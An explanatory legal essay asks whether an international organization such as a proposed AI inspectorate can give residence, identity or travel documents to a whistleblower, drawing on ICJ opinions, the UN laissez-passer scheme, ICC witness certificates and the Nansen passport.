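# Whether an international organization can give protected persons residence, identity or travel documents

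## What does a protected person need, and what may an international organization lawfully provide?

An international organization is a body with its own legal personality that states create, usually by treaty. Examples include the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. Some of these organizations rely on people who run risks by helping them, such as a witness who testifies about a militia in her home town, or a scientist who tells inspectors about a laboratory that a government has hidden. A protected person is someone whom an organization has undertaken to keep safe, and sometimes that person can be safe only in another country.

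A person needs documents and permissions to move lawfully to another country, and governments issue nearly all of them. This is a problem for a protected person, who may have reported or testified against the government that would normally issue their passport. No single treaty determines how far an organization can take over that government's role. That depends largely on the powers states have given the organization and on what other states have promised it. Refugee law also matters, since it binds states whether or not an organization is involved.

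Suppose a national of state A works as an engineer on a large AI project that A has hidden in breach of a treaty. The engineer reports the project to an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would verify compliance with such a treaty. The inspectorate has its seat in state B, its host state. The engineer can no longer live safely in A and hopes to settle in state C.

### Five things the engineer needs

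A protected person first needs proof of identity, because officials in B and C have to know who has arrived. The engineer may have left A without papers, or may hold a passport that A has since cancelled. A card or certificate with a name, a photograph and a date of birth meets this need, but it does not entitle its holder to cross a border.

For that, the engineer needs a travel document, usually a passport. Border officials use it to check identity and as an assurance that the issuing state will take the holder back, since a state that admits visitors wants to know where they can go afterwards. The engineer also needs permission to enter C, normally a visa, and separate permission to stay there, normally a residence permit. Three months as a tourist would not be enough, because living in C means renting a flat and holding a job. Finally, nationality is the lasting legal bond between a person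 and a state. A national can live in the state without a permit, can normally get its passport and can ask its diplomats for help abroad. The engineer already has A's nationality, but A's diplomats work for the government that the engineer has just reported.

Most travellers never notice that these five things are separate, because a passport from a well-regarded state proves identity, opens many borders without a visa and reflects a nationality, but people in flight notice quickly. The 1951 Refugee Convention, the main treaty on people who flee persecution, treats identity papers and travel documents separately. Article 27, as reprinted by AALCO (an organization of Asian and African states that advises its members on international law), requires a state to issue identity papers to any refugee in its territory who has no valid travel document. Article 28 requires a state to issue travel documents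 only to refugees who are lawfully staying in its territory, and allows it to refuse even them for compelling reasons of national security or public order. A refugee who crossed the border without permission last week can therefore claim an identity paper but has no right to a travel document.

A refugee's travel document, like a passport, is not a visa. The state that issues it must readmit the holder while it is valid, but a schedule to the Convention preserves each state's own rules on admission, transit and residence. A visa is also not a residence permit. Under AALCO's articles on the treatment of foreigners, a state may admit someone for transit, tourism or study on condition that the person does not settle permanently.

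A residence permit alone also leaves gaps. If C gives the engineer a residence permit but no travel document, the engineer can live and work in C. However, the engineer cannot easily fly to B to answer the inspectors' questions, and might have trouble getting back into C after leaving.

### Where an organization's powers come from

Unlike a state, an international organization needs permission to issue passports, because it starts with only the powers its founders gave it. The difficult cases are those where the founders did not consider the power in question.

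One such case arose in September 1948, when assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to a UN agent. The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, contains no answer. The court's reasoning in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) remains the usual starting point for arguments about what an organization may do beyond what its treaty expressly allows.

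The International Court of Justice first considered whether the UN had legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law. The Charter's terms did not settle the question, but the Charter gave the UN organs and special tasks, required members to assist it, and provided for agreements between the UN and its members. A 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities (its exemptions from national law) also created rights and duties between the UN and each state that signed. The Court reasoned that all this made sense only if the UN could hold rights of its own, and concluded that it was an international person. It added that the UN was not a state, still less a "super-State". A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, whereas an organization's rights and duties depend on its purposes and functions, as its founding documents specify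 or imply them and as practice develops them.

The International Court of Justice then reasoned that an organization has, besides the powers written in its treaty, those that belong to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". It applied that standard to the claim for compensation. The UN sends people into dangerous places, and an injured agent's home state may have no legal ground for a claim, or no wish to bring one. An agent who had to rely on a home government for protection also might not act independently of it. The court therefore found that the UN could claim for the agent's injuries as well as its own losses, even against the agent's own state.

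Much of this reasoning applies to the engineer, because someone who depends on state A for protection can hardly inform on it. But three features of the opinion limit its use.

The International Court of Justice's 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion concerned agents, and it defined an agent broadly as anyone whom the organization has charged with carrying out one of its functions or helping to do so. An engineer who comes forward unasked does not meet that definition, but one whom the inspectors ask to go back and copy files might.

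The power at stake was also modest. It allowed the UN to claim compensation after an injury, on the ground that a state had broken an obligation owed to the UN itself. The judges expressly left it to a person's home state, as a rule, to enforce another state's general duties towards foreigners. The opinion does not oblige any state to let anyone in.

In the International Court of Justice's 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, all fifteen judges agreed that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but only eleven agreed that it could claim for damage to the victim. The judges split over whether the organization's power extended to an individual's interests, and a power to issue documents to individuals and move them would extend considerably further.

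The International Court of Justice also set a limit on organizations' powers in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. The court declined to answer because the question fell outside the WHO's field. It explained that international organizations, unlike states, do not have general competence. Under the "principle of speciality", states give them powers, and the limits of those powers depend on the common interests that those states have entrusted to them. Implied powers are subject to the same limits.

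The International Court of Justice held that the WHO had no power to ask it whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The WHO's constitution lists its functions in 22 paragraphs, and none of them mentions the lawfulness of anything hazardous to health. The judges accepted that the WHO could study the effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to treat victims, but it would do the same work whether or not the bombing was lawful, so it did not need a legal ruling. The last paragraph lets the WHO take "all necessary action" to attain its objective, but this did not give it the power to ask. The court also held that a majority vote of the WHO's members, even one that followed the rules of procedure, could not give the organization a power it lacked.

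### Can a power to issue documents be implied?

Suppose the AI treaty gives the inspectorate the task of receiving reports about violations but doesn't mention papers for the people who make them. The inspectorate's lawyers would rely on the 1949 opinion to argue that the power to issue such papers is essential to that task. Inspectors looking for a hidden project need insiders, they would say, and insiders will keep quiet if reporting leaves them stranded without papers, since their home state is the government least likely to help them.

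State A's lawyers would cite the WHO case in reply, and they would have a fair point. The inspectors can read the engineer's report and act on it even if the engineer has no travel document, much as doctors can treat burns from a nuclear weapon without a ruling on whether its use was legal. The passport offices of States B and C could issue the engineer a document tomorrow. If states can issue the document, it is hard to call it essential that the inspectorate do so. The inspectorate would need to show that states do not issue such documents, or issue them too slowly to keep people alive, and that people stop reporting as a result. A new inspectorate would have no record from which to prove these facts.

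State A might also argue that issuing these papers is another UN body's job. In 1996 the judges interpreted the WHO's powers in light of the UN system as a whole, in which a specialized agency (an autonomous organization linked to the UN by agreement) may not encroach on the responsibilities of other parts of the system. If the inspectorate were such an agency, A could argue that papers for people in flight are the responsibility of UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency. The analogy is loose because many reporters will not be refugees, but a reluctant state could still use it.

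The outcome of the argument probably depends on the type of document. Ordinary legal capacity should cover a signed statement identifying the bearer and saying that the inspectorate has undertaken to protect them, since this is little more than a letter. Under Article 104 of the Charter, as summarized in the United Nations' *Privileges and Immunities*, the UN has the legal capacity its functions require in each member's territory, and treaties that set up organizations commonly contain a similar clause. A booklet in passport form is a harder case because it is meant to have an effect at other states' borders, and a judge who applied the WHO opinion strictly could find that the founders never gave the inspectorate the power to issue one.

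An international organization cannot give a protected person nationality on any reading of the law. The UN's own staff were the best candidates for something like a UN nationality, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice refused to equate their bond with the UN with the bond between a state and its nationals. Reporting to an organization creates a weaker bond than years of service, so it does not make someone a national either.

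Immunities are no substitute for these documents either. Garcia (2005) explains in *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations* that states grant them to protect an organization's autonomy and to stop any member from interfering unreasonably with its work. Under the UN's 1946 convention, they cover officials, representatives of member states, and experts on mission, who carry out tasks for the UN but are not on its staff. An engineer with no task from the inspectorate belongs to none of these groups. Even for those who have it, immunity from a country's courts does not confer a right to settle there.

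An AI treaty should state the power explicitly, because a general clause about taking all necessary measures was not enough for the WHO. Later practice could eventually fill a gap, since judges interpreting a founding treaty consider practice that shows the parties' agreement about its meaning. But in the WHO's case, in 1996, the judges found no such practice on the lawfulness of weapons. The engineer needs papers this month and cannot wait for practice to develop.

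### Issuing a document and obliging a state to accept it

Suppose the drafters take that advice, and the treaty expressly allows the inspectorate to issue travel documents to people it protects. The inspectorate can then lawfully issue one to the engineer. When the engineer presents it at the airport in C, the border officer checks whether C's law allows entry on such a document. If C has never agreed to accept it, the officer can turn the engineer away without either the officer or C breaking any rule.

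An international organization's competence to issue a document comes from its founding treaty, but a state's duty to accept that document must come from the state's own consent or a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The governments that met in Geneva in 1951 to adopt the Refugee Convention distinguished between issuing documents and recognizing them. UNHCR's *Convention and Protocol Relating to the Status of Refugees* reproduces their unanimous recommendation, in which they called both the issue and the recognition of travel documents necessary for refugees to move and resettle, and urged governments "to issue or to recognize" documents under an earlier agreement until the new Convention's obligations took hold. A document that one government issues and no other recognizes is useful only inside the issuing government's borders. An organization has no territory of its own, so its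 document is useful only where states recognize it.

States can consent in several ways. The most straightforward is to write a duty to accept the organization's documents into its founding treaty. A single state can also make a separate agreement with the organization. The laissez-passer, a travel document that the UN issues to its officials, depends on a promise of acceptance in the 1946 convention. States may also accept a document as a courtesy, without promising to. That may get the engineer through the airport, but the government can later stop accepting the document, for example after a change of minister or at state A's request.

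Consent can also be partial. C might accept the inspectorate's booklet as proof of identity and agree to stamp visas in it, but still refuse the engineer a visa. Or C might issue a visa and refuse a residence permit when the visa expires. A promise to recognize a travel document meets one of the engineer's five needs and perhaps a second, identity. If drafters want the engineer to be able to live in C, they need an explicit promise about residence.

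### States outside the treaty, and the Security Council

A treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state agrees, so a clause in the AI treaty about the inspectorate's documents would not require a state that had stayed out to accept them. This matters even if C has joined, because the engineer's flight may connect through a fourth state, D, which has not joined and whose officials have never heard of the inspectorate.

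In its 1949 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that fifty states, then the vast majority of the international community, could create an entity with "objective international personality", whose legal existence even non-members could not deny. The question arose because the UN was considering a claim over Bernadotte's death against Israel, which had not yet joined the UN. The ruling concerns the organization's existence and standing. The Court assumed for the purpose of its answer that the non-member was already responsible for the damage, and it declined to discuss how that responsibility might arise. So a non-member may have to face a claim from the UN when it has broken a rule that binds it, but it does not take on the promises that members have made to each other. It is also far from clear that an inspectorate founded by a dozen states would have objective personality, since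 the judges relied on the number of founders.

Only the Security Council could require nearly every state at once to accept documents. As the judges noted in 1949, the Charter requires UN members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, whereas the General Assembly can only make recommendations to them. A Council decision in mandatory terms would therefore bind every UN member, including those outside the AI treaty. If the Assembly instead invited all states to honour the inspectorate's documents, its resolution would carry political weight but create no legal duty. Even the duty created by a Council decision would rest on consent, because each member agreed to be subject to such decisions when it joined the UN.

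The Council uses this power to control the movements of named people, mostly to keep them where they are. In 2011 three prisoners from the Democratic Republic of the Congo came to The Hague to testify at the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. One of them was under a Council travel ban. The Dutch authorities had asked for the ban to be lifted temporarily, and according to the court registry's submissions, reported in the court's decision (International Criminal Court, 2011), the exemption covered only the witness's appearance in court. If the Council can require states to keep a person out, there is a reasonable argument that it could also require them to honour a person's papers. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision, so the engineer should not expect the Council's help if state A is one of the five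 or a close ally of one.

### Residence, territory and the rule against sending people back

Permission to stay is the need an organization is least able to meet. A residence permit is a state's permission to live on its land. An organization may own or rent offices, and a headquarters agreement (a treaty with the host state about the organization's seat) may protect them from police searches, but the land remains part of the host state. Because an organization has no territory, it cannot grant residence itself, and its founding treaty can only oblige states to do so.

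Refugee law gives the engineer some protection that does not depend on the inspectorate. The Convention defines a refugee as someone who is outside their country of nationality, has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion, and cannot or, because of that fear, will not turn to that country for protection. UNHCR's *Advisory Opinion on the Extraterritorial Application of Non-Refoulement Obligations* explains that a person is a refugee as soon as they meet this definition, and that official recognition only declares that status.

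Whether the engineer meets the definition is arguable. Fear of prosecution for leaking secrets is not enough in itself, because the danger has to be connected to one of the five listed grounds. The engineer's lawyer would say that exposing a government's breach of a treaty expresses a political opinion, or that A will treat it as one. C's officials might instead see an employee who broke a confidentiality law. The Convention also excludes people who receive protection or assistance from a UN agency other than UNHCR. UNHCR gives the example of Palestinian refugees under the care of a separate agency. A court might never apply this exclusion to a handful of informants, but if the inspectorate were a UN agency, its founders could easily rule out that reading with a sentence in its treaty.

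The central protection is non-refoulement, the rule against sending a person to a place where they face persecution or other serious harm. It covers expulsion, extradition and informal handovers, and it applies even before anyone has ruled on the person's status. The Refugee Convention lets a state make an exception for a refugee if it has reasonable grounds to regard them as a danger to its security. Human rights law contains a parallel rule, for example on torture, and UNHCR takes the position that this rule has no exceptions. The Convention's member states declared in 2001 that non-refoulement is also part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. State D would therefore have to consider the rule before sending the engineer to A, even though it had no obligation to recognize the inspectorate's booklet.

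The rule forbids return to danger but gives no right to asylum in any particular state. C may send the engineer on to another safe country or offer only temporary shelter. The engineer would then be safe from A, but may be in a place where they know nobody and cannot work.

The case of the three Congolese witnesses shows how little an international organization can do to apply the rule of non-refoulement itself. After testifying at the International Criminal Court, they feared going home and asked for asylum in the Netherlands. The Dutch government argued that the witnesses were under the court's jurisdiction and that the court should assess the risk in the light of non-refoulement. The judges refused, holding that their duty was to protect witnesses from dangers that came from cooperating with the court, and that an asylum claim raised different questions under different criteria. The court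 accepted that, as an organization with legal personality, it could not disregard the customary rule. But it had no territory, so it could not apply the rule in the ordinary sense, and its member states' duty to cooperate did not allow it to compel any of them to take a person in. Only the Dutch authorities could decide what the Netherlands owed the witnesses.

The legal scholar Pulvirenti, in *Undesirable and Unreturnable Individuals*, argues that the rule does bind the court, and points out that the witnesses went back to the Congo although they feared for their lives and had asked for asylum. The objection has force in principle. An organization that holds people and then hands them to a government can do the same harm as a state that deports them, and it seems wrong to excuse the organization because it has no territory. But a duty not to return someone does not give that person a place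 to live. An inspectorate that accepted Pulvirenti's view would have to refuse to hand the engineer over to A, and then find a state willing to let the engineer stay.

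## Who can travel on a United Nations laissez-passer or certificate?

The United Nations already issues its officials something close to a passport, called a laissez-passer, for crossing borders on UN business. It is a booklet with a photograph, a machine-readable data page and blank pages for visas. *Review of the Management of the United Nations Laissez-Passer* (Münch, Tang and Wynes, 2005) reported more than 70,000 in circulation. If the engineer could carry one, the border officer in state C would at least recognize it, but the UN is strict about who qualifies.

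### What states promised in 1946

Article VII of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) deals with travel. Section 24 allows the UN to issue laissez-passers to its officials and requires members to accept them as valid travel documents.

Members can still require visas. Section 25 requires them to handle a laissez-passer holder's visa application "as speedily as possible" if the holder also has a certificate of travel on UN business, but Article VII does not oblige them to grant the visa. Officials have a better argument for admission under Section 18, which exempts them, their spouses and their dependent relatives from immigration restrictions and from the registration of foreigners. A state that refused to admit an official on UN business would find it hard to reconcile the refusal with that exemption.

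Section 26 extends some of this help to "experts and other persons" who have no laissez-passer but carry a certificate that they are travelling on UN business. They too get quick visa handling and help with speedy travel. The convention does not define "other persons", and someone who flies to Geneva for an interview with UN investigators could plausibly count. However, members never promised to accept the certificate as a travel document, so its holder also needs a passport.

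The last two sections matter less to the engineer. Section 27 gives the UN's most senior officials the same travel facilities as diplomats, and Section 28 lets the specialized agencies include their own officials in the scheme by agreement with the UN.

### Who gets one today

Under its current procedure, the UN can issue a laissez-passer only to an official who needs to travel abroad for work (United Nations, 2021). An official is someone with a letter of appointment under the organization's staff rules, or someone whom the Secretary-General has otherwise identified as an official under the 1946 convention. The procedure treats eligibility as a matter of treaty law, so the issuing offices must refuse anyone who is not an official, however good the reason for asking.

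Goodwill ambassadors, consultants, experts, contractors, interns and UN Volunteers fall outside the definition. Host states have sometimes agreed to widen it. Münch and colleagues found that some UN agreements with host states gave UN Volunteers laissez-passers and a status similar to that of officials.

Officials may use the booklet only for international travel that their organization has paid for or authorized. They may not take it on holiday or show it to a bank, unless a state's own regulations require them to use it for residence or identification. It is valid for five years. It remains UN property, and officials must return it when they leave their jobs. The United Nations strongly recommends holding back a departing official's last pay until the booklet arrives.

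A laissez-passer complements a national passport and does not replace it, which is the worst obstacle for someone fleeing their own government. Applicants must supply a copy of the data page of a valid passport from their country of nationality, and they must carry both documents on official travel. If state A has cancelled the engineer's passport, the application fails, even if the engineer has a UN job.

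The UN asks for a national passport because it keeps no register of births and depends largely on a government's word that applicants are who they claim to be. This check matters because electronic passports have become so hard to forge that criminals now more often lie about who they are and apply for a real one. The passport requirement comes from the UN's own procedure, not the 1946 convention, and the under-secretary-general in charge may make exceptions that do not violate the treaties. The UN could therefore in principle issue a laissez-passer to a staff member whose government had cancelled their passport, but it would have to satisfy other states that it had checked the person's identity some other way.

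The certificate under Section 26 is weaker than the laissez-passer. The 2021 procedure states that it is not a legal travel document and can be used only with a valid national passport. In effect, it introduces the holder to visa officers. The UN issues it to experts on mission and other people travelling on UN business, who must show a service agreement, an appointment letter or similar proof. It normally expires with the agreement or the mission, although the issuing office can add six months if official travel requires it.

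### The IAEA, other inspectorates and reluctant states

Many organizations use the UN's booklet instead of printing their own. According to Münch and colleagues, the specialized agencies rely on a 1947 convention and the IAEA on a 1959 agreement, and both treaties require member states to accept the laissez-passer. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check compliance with the ban on those weapons, gained use of the laissez-passer through an agreement with the UN. The International Criminal Court is also on the 2021 list of users.

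In 2005 one agency, the International Labour Organization, still issued laissez-passers itself, under a 1950 arrangement with the UN. Münch and colleagues found no compelling reason for the exception and recommended ending it, because scattered issuing offices make fraud easier. By 2021 the UN had only two issuing offices, in New York and Geneva, and listed the International Labour Organization as a client of the Geneva office.

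An AI inspectorate could join the scheme in the same way. Its founders would include the laissez-passer in a treaty on its privileges and immunities, and the inspectorate would then make an agreement with the UN. Its inspectors would get a document that border computers can already read, which would be very useful to a new organization. The scheme would not help people who give the inspectors information, because the other organizations' arrangements are also for officials.

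Even for officials, the laissez-passer is more useful in some countries than in others. Between 2012 and 2021 the number of states that let holders in without a visa for official travel rose by more than 60 per cent, but other states still require one. Some states refuse entry if the laissez-passer contains visas or stamps from certain other countries, so the UN issues duplicates to staff who must visit both.

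Other states limit the immunities that go with UN service. The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) lists Canada, Laos, Nepal, Thailand, Turkey and the United States as having made reservations to parts of the convention's article on officials, and Mexico and the United States as having done so for the article on experts. The reservations concern these states' own nationals or habitual residents. They do not affect the duty to accept the laissez-passer, but they could matter a great deal to a reporter whose home state had made one.

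The United Nations also issues a family certificate to officials' spouses and children. It is not an official travel document, but some countries prefer to put visas in it, for example when they have no diplomatic relations with the country that issued the holder's passport.

### Could the engineer become an official?

The most direct way to get the engineer a laissez-passer is to offer the engineer a job. The job could be a real one, because an inspectorate that verifies AI projects needs people who know how such projects run. As an official with privileges like those in the UN convention, the engineer would be exempt from immigration restrictions, along with a spouse and dependent children. Of the statuses under the convention, this is the closest to residence, and it might be nearly as good as residence while the job lasts.

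The job would have to be genuine, though. The United Nations convention obliges the organization to cooperate with members to prevent abuse of its privileges, and A would certainly call an appointment without real work an abuse. This requirement excludes most reporters, because an inspectorate can find work for an engineer but probably not for a cleaner who noticed an unmarked server hall.

Appointing a protected person as an official could also expose them. Under Section 17 of the convention, the Secretary-General tells members' governments the names of officials from time to time. If the AI treaty copied that clause, A would learn that its missing engineer worked for the inspectorate and could guess in which city. The drafters would need to exempt protected persons.

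An ordinary official's immunity covers only words and acts in an official capacity. An engineer who copied files in March and joined the staff in June would have no immunity for the copying. A laissez-passer is for official trips only, so the engineer could not use it to visit a sick parent in a third country.

### The Mazilu case

Expert status is easier to give. The leading case on it concerns Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer whose government would not let him leave the country. Romania had nominated him to a sub-commission that studied discrimination and the protection of minorities, and the UN Commission on Human Rights elected him to it in March 1984. In 1985 the sub-commission asked him to write a report on human rights and young people.

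The report was due in August 1987, but neither it nor its author, Mazilu, appeared in Geneva. Romania's mission there wrote that he had suffered a heart attack and was in hospital, and a telegram signed "D. Mazilu" gave the same explanation. Mazilu writes in *First person* that he had put information about abuses in Romania into the report, and that Nicolae Ceaușescu's government had detained him and passed the detention off as an illness.

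The UN's human rights staff then spent more than a year trying to reach Mazilu. They sent him documents for the report, but in letters postmarked December 1987 he wrote that he had not received their earlier messages. They also tried to get him a plane ticket. In January 1988 he told them that he had been in hospital twice, that the government had forced him out of his posts, and that the authorities were refusing him a travel permit. He later said that a commission from the foreign ministry had asked him to give up the report voluntarily, and that he had refused. Meanwhile another Romanian, newly elected to the sub-commission, offered to write the report instead. The UN replied that only the sub-commission or a body above it could replace Mazilu.

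In August 1988 the sub-commission cabled Mazilu a special invitation, which never reached him, and the UN information centre in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat in New York told UN officials that this was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and that nobody would be allowed to visit.

In January 1989, Romania argued that a rapporteur (someone a UN body appoints to study a subject and report back) worked only occasionally and so was not an expert on mission. Even if he were, it said, his privileges would begin only when he left on a journey for the mission, and in his own country he could have immunity only for what he did or wrote for the UN. On this view, a government could deny an expert protection by keeping him at home.

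In May 1989 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether Section 22 of the convention, which covers experts, applied to Mazilu. Romania objected that it had never consented to the case. When it joined the convention, it had entered a reservation to Section 30, which sends disputes to the court and makes the resulting opinion decisive. The Council had avoided this problem by asking for ordinary legal advice under the UN Charter. The court held that such a request did not need Romania's consent, though the answer would not bind Romania.

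On 15 December 1989 the judges unanimously ruled that Section 22 applied. They found that the convention does not define an expert on mission, so they looked at its purpose, which is to let the UN entrust tasks to people who are not on its staff and to keep them independent. Whether someone qualifies as an expert depends on "the nature of their mission", not on pay, a contract or the length of the work. The UN had already used such people to mediate, investigate and establish facts.

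The court also rejected Romania's argument about travel. It reasoned that "mission" had once meant a journey but had long since come to mean, in both English and French, any task entrusted to a person. Section 22 therefore protects an expert for the whole mission, even if the expert never leaves home.

The judges then considered whether an expert could rely on these immunities against their own state. The convention expressly rules this out for government representatives, but not for officials or experts. The court saw a reason for the difference, since an expert whose own government can arrest them is not independent of it. Several states had also made reservations about their own nationals, which the judges took as confirmation, because the reservations would have been pointless if the convention did not protect nationals against their own state. An expert can therefore invoke Section 22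 against their own state unless it has validly made such a reservation. Romania's only relevant reservation concerned disputes, so Mazilu could invoke Section 22 against Romania.

The court's opinion did Mazilu little good. The Council had not asked which immunities he had or whether Romania had violated them, and the court did not order anyone to release him. His report had already reached Geneva in instalments, which he had sent out at considerable risk, and the UN had published it in July. On the night of 21 December, six days after the opinion, the secret police moved him, his wife and his son to a prison. Ceaușescu fled Bucharest the next day (United Nations, 1990), and Mazilu went free as the regime collapsed. There is no sign that the opinion played any part in his release. It did help later experts, because their governments could no longer plausibly argue that immunity begins only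 when an expert leaves the country.

### Could the engineer become an expert on mission?

Under the Mazilu opinion, the engineer would probably qualify as an expert if an inspectorate with a clause like Section 22 assigned them a task, such as writing a technical account of the hidden project. The engineer would not need a salary or staff post, and could qualify while still inside A, when the danger of arrest is greatest.

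Under the United Nations convention, an expert on mission is immune from arrest and detention, which is more than an ordinary official gets. The expert's papers are inviolable, and the expert may use codes to communicate with the UN. But Section 22, which grants these protections, doesn't exempt experts from immigration restrictions, as Section 18 does for officials and Section 11 does for government representatives. This is a serious gap for the engineer, who needs to leave A and enter C.

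| Status under the 1946 convention | Document | Immune from arrest? | Exempt from immigration restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | Laissez-passer | Only in respect of official words and acts | Yes |
| Expert on mission | UN certificate | Yes, during the mission | No |
| Other person travelling on UN business | UN certificate | No | No |

Timing is also a problem. The immunity covers what an expert says, writes or does in the course of the mission, but most reporters have already broken their employer's rules, and perhaps the law, before any inspector hears of them. An inspectorate cannot backdate a mission to cover files the engineer copied last year, although immunity from arrest would in practice protect the engineer until the mission ended.

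The appointment could also look like a trick. An expert studies something for the organization, whereas a witness tells it what they saw. The Mazilu opinion allows for fact-finding missions, but the judges based their reasoning on independent work for the UN. If an inspectorate called every informant an expert, states might doubt the status of its real experts.

### Who decides what the mission covers?

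A government can accept that someone is a UN expert and still argue that particular words or acts had nothing to do with the expert's mission. This happened to Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who served as the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. Companies sued him in Malaysia for defamation over a magazine interview he gave about Malaysian courts. The dispute was over whether the interview was part of his mission. Malaysia acknowledged that he was an expert on mission, according to a summary of the proceedings reprinted in the Kentucky YMCA's *Advisory Case ICJ KUNA 2020* (2015).

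In 1999 the International Court of Justice held that he was immune for what he had told the magazine. The UN Secretary-General had found that he spoke in the course of his mission. The court held that such a finding creates a presumption, which national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. It also held that the government should have passed the finding to its judges, who had to decide on immunity first. Malaysia, unlike Romania, had accepted the disputes clause, so the opinion was decisive for both sides. The Malaysian courts had stayed the lawsuits to wait for it.

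This is an advantage for a reporter. If A prosecuted the engineer over a report written for the inspectorate, and the AI treaty followed the UN model, the head of the inspectorate would decide first whether the report was part of the mission. A's judges could not easily overrule that finding. But the 1946 convention grants immunities in the interests of the UN, not for the individual's benefit. The Secretary-General must waive them where they would obstruct justice and waiving them would not harm the UN's interests.

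Because of that purpose, immunity covers only the organization's work and doesn't give anyone a place to live. Once the mission ends, the expert keeps immunity for what they said and did during it but loses immunity from arrest. Immunity was the right remedy for Cumaraswamy because he needed a lawsuit stopped and didn't need to move to another country. An engineer who can never safely return to A needs protection that continues after the work ends.

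### The International Criminal Court's certificate for witnesses

States have agreed to a document for people who are neither staff nor experts. Many witnesses at the International Criminal Court must cross borders to testify. In 2002, the court's member states negotiated a separate agreement on its privileges and immunities. Under Article 19, the court gives a witness a document certifying that it requires them to appear and stating for how long.

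A witness who produces this document is immune from arrest and detention as far as the appearance requires, including on the journeys to and from the court. Immunity for the testimony continues afterwards. The agreement also exempts witnesses from immigration restrictions when they travel to testify. The UN convention does not give even its experts this exemption. If a state still requires a visa, it must process the application quickly and free of charge.

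This is a much better precedent for the engineer than the UN certificate, because it covers witnesses for the information they can give, so nobody has to invent a job or mission for them. An AI treaty could adopt it almost unchanged for people inspectors want to interview. It is still not a passport. The same agreement obliges states to accept travel documents only when they are held by the court's judges, senior officers and staff, so a witness without a passport must get one from a government.

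The document also has an end date. It covers the trip to the court, the days of testimony and the trip back. The three Congolese witnesses who asked the Netherlands for asylum had finished testifying and feared the trip back.

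## Who issued the Nansen passport, and why did states accept it?

The best-known travel paper for people without a government's protection is the Nansen passport, which refugees from Russia began to carry in 1922. It is named after Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer and diplomat whom the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had appointed High Commissioner for Russian Refugees in 1921. Governments issued the passport, not Nansen's office, so it does not give an AI inspectorate a strong precedent for issuing its own passport to the engineer.

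Many accounts, including some by official institutions, misidentify who issued the Nansen passport. According to The Moscow Times' *Today in History, July 5* (2013), the League of Nations resolved on 5 July 1922 to issue passports to stateless refugees. The heading of the Department of State's *Acceptance by the United States of certificates of identity*, a collection of letters from 1922 to 1924, also describes the League as the issuer. The Library of Congress' *Passport Request, Nansen Office in Berlin* (1932), a catalogue entry for a photograph, instead names the Nansen International Office for Refugees, which took over much of the League's refugee work after Nansen died in 1930.

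Under every League-era agreement on refugees' travel papers, the authorities of the country where the refugee lived issued the document, and its legal value came from that state's sovereignty, according to a 1945 survey of all the agreements. The survey was done by the staff of the Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees, which governments had set up to help people fleeing Nazi Germany, and appears in the Committee's *Preparatory Documents concerning the adoption of an Identity and Travel Document* (1946). A Russian in Paris therefore carried a French document that followed an international model. The early forms were titled "Certificate of Identity", and the words "Nansen Passport" first appeared on a model form in 1935.

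### What the League's office did

In late 1921 the Soviet government stripped Russians abroad of their citizenship. Nansen (1923), in *Report on the Work of the High Commission for Refugees*, put the number of Russian refugees in Europe at more than 1.5 million. Most had no passport, or had one that very few governments recognized. Host states could give the refugees papers, but the countries they hoped to move to usually refused to honour these.

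*The Legal Status of Russian Refugees, 1921–1936* (White 2017) describes the proposed remedies. Nansen could issue identity certificates under the League's authority, but these would have given refugees no legal protection. Host states could instead issue twelve-month passports, renewable for good behaviour. Many Russian organizations wanted the old Tsarist consulates to keep representing the refugees. The boldest proposal, apparently from Nansen's office, was to put Constantinople under League control so that states could send unwanted refugees there. Its supporters thought governments would admit refugees more readily if they could send them away again.

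Governments eventually chose a certificate that each would issue on a common model. Nansen proposed a form in March 1922, and the League's Council, its executive body, recommended it to governments. Their replies did not settle the matter, so he called a conference in Geneva, where delegates of sixteen governments agreed on an arrangement on 5 July. His office then tried to persuade other states to join.

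In some countries the League's staff also helped refugees obtain certificates. Before issuing one, a government had to satisfy itself that the applicant was a refugee from a group the agreements covered. The Intergovernmental Committee on Refugees found that some governments relied on refugee organizations to vouch for applicants, some wanted the League's representative to confirm or recommend them, and others used their own records. The Library of Congress photograph of a certificate request at the Berlin office fits this supporting role. An inspectorate could similarly help the engineer by confirming to state B's passport office who the engineer is and why the engineer cannot ask state A for a passport.

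### What states promised in 1922

The 1922 arrangement gave Russian refugees a certificate on which a state willing to admit them could put a visa. The state's consul could instead treat the certificate as proof of identity and issue a new one. States on the route would grant transit visas, subject to their own rules, once the holder had a visa for the final destination. Destitute refugees paid nothing for the certificate unless national law required a fee.

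States kept control of almost everything else. The arrangement left their laws on foreigners intact and did not oblige them to admit anyone. The certificate became invalid if its holder entered Russia. A holder who went abroad could not return to the issuing country without special permission, written on the document. An earlier draft by the League's legal staff and Russian émigré lawyers would have given refugees free movement and the right to work, but France, according to White, had it changed because it infringed too much on states' sovereignty.

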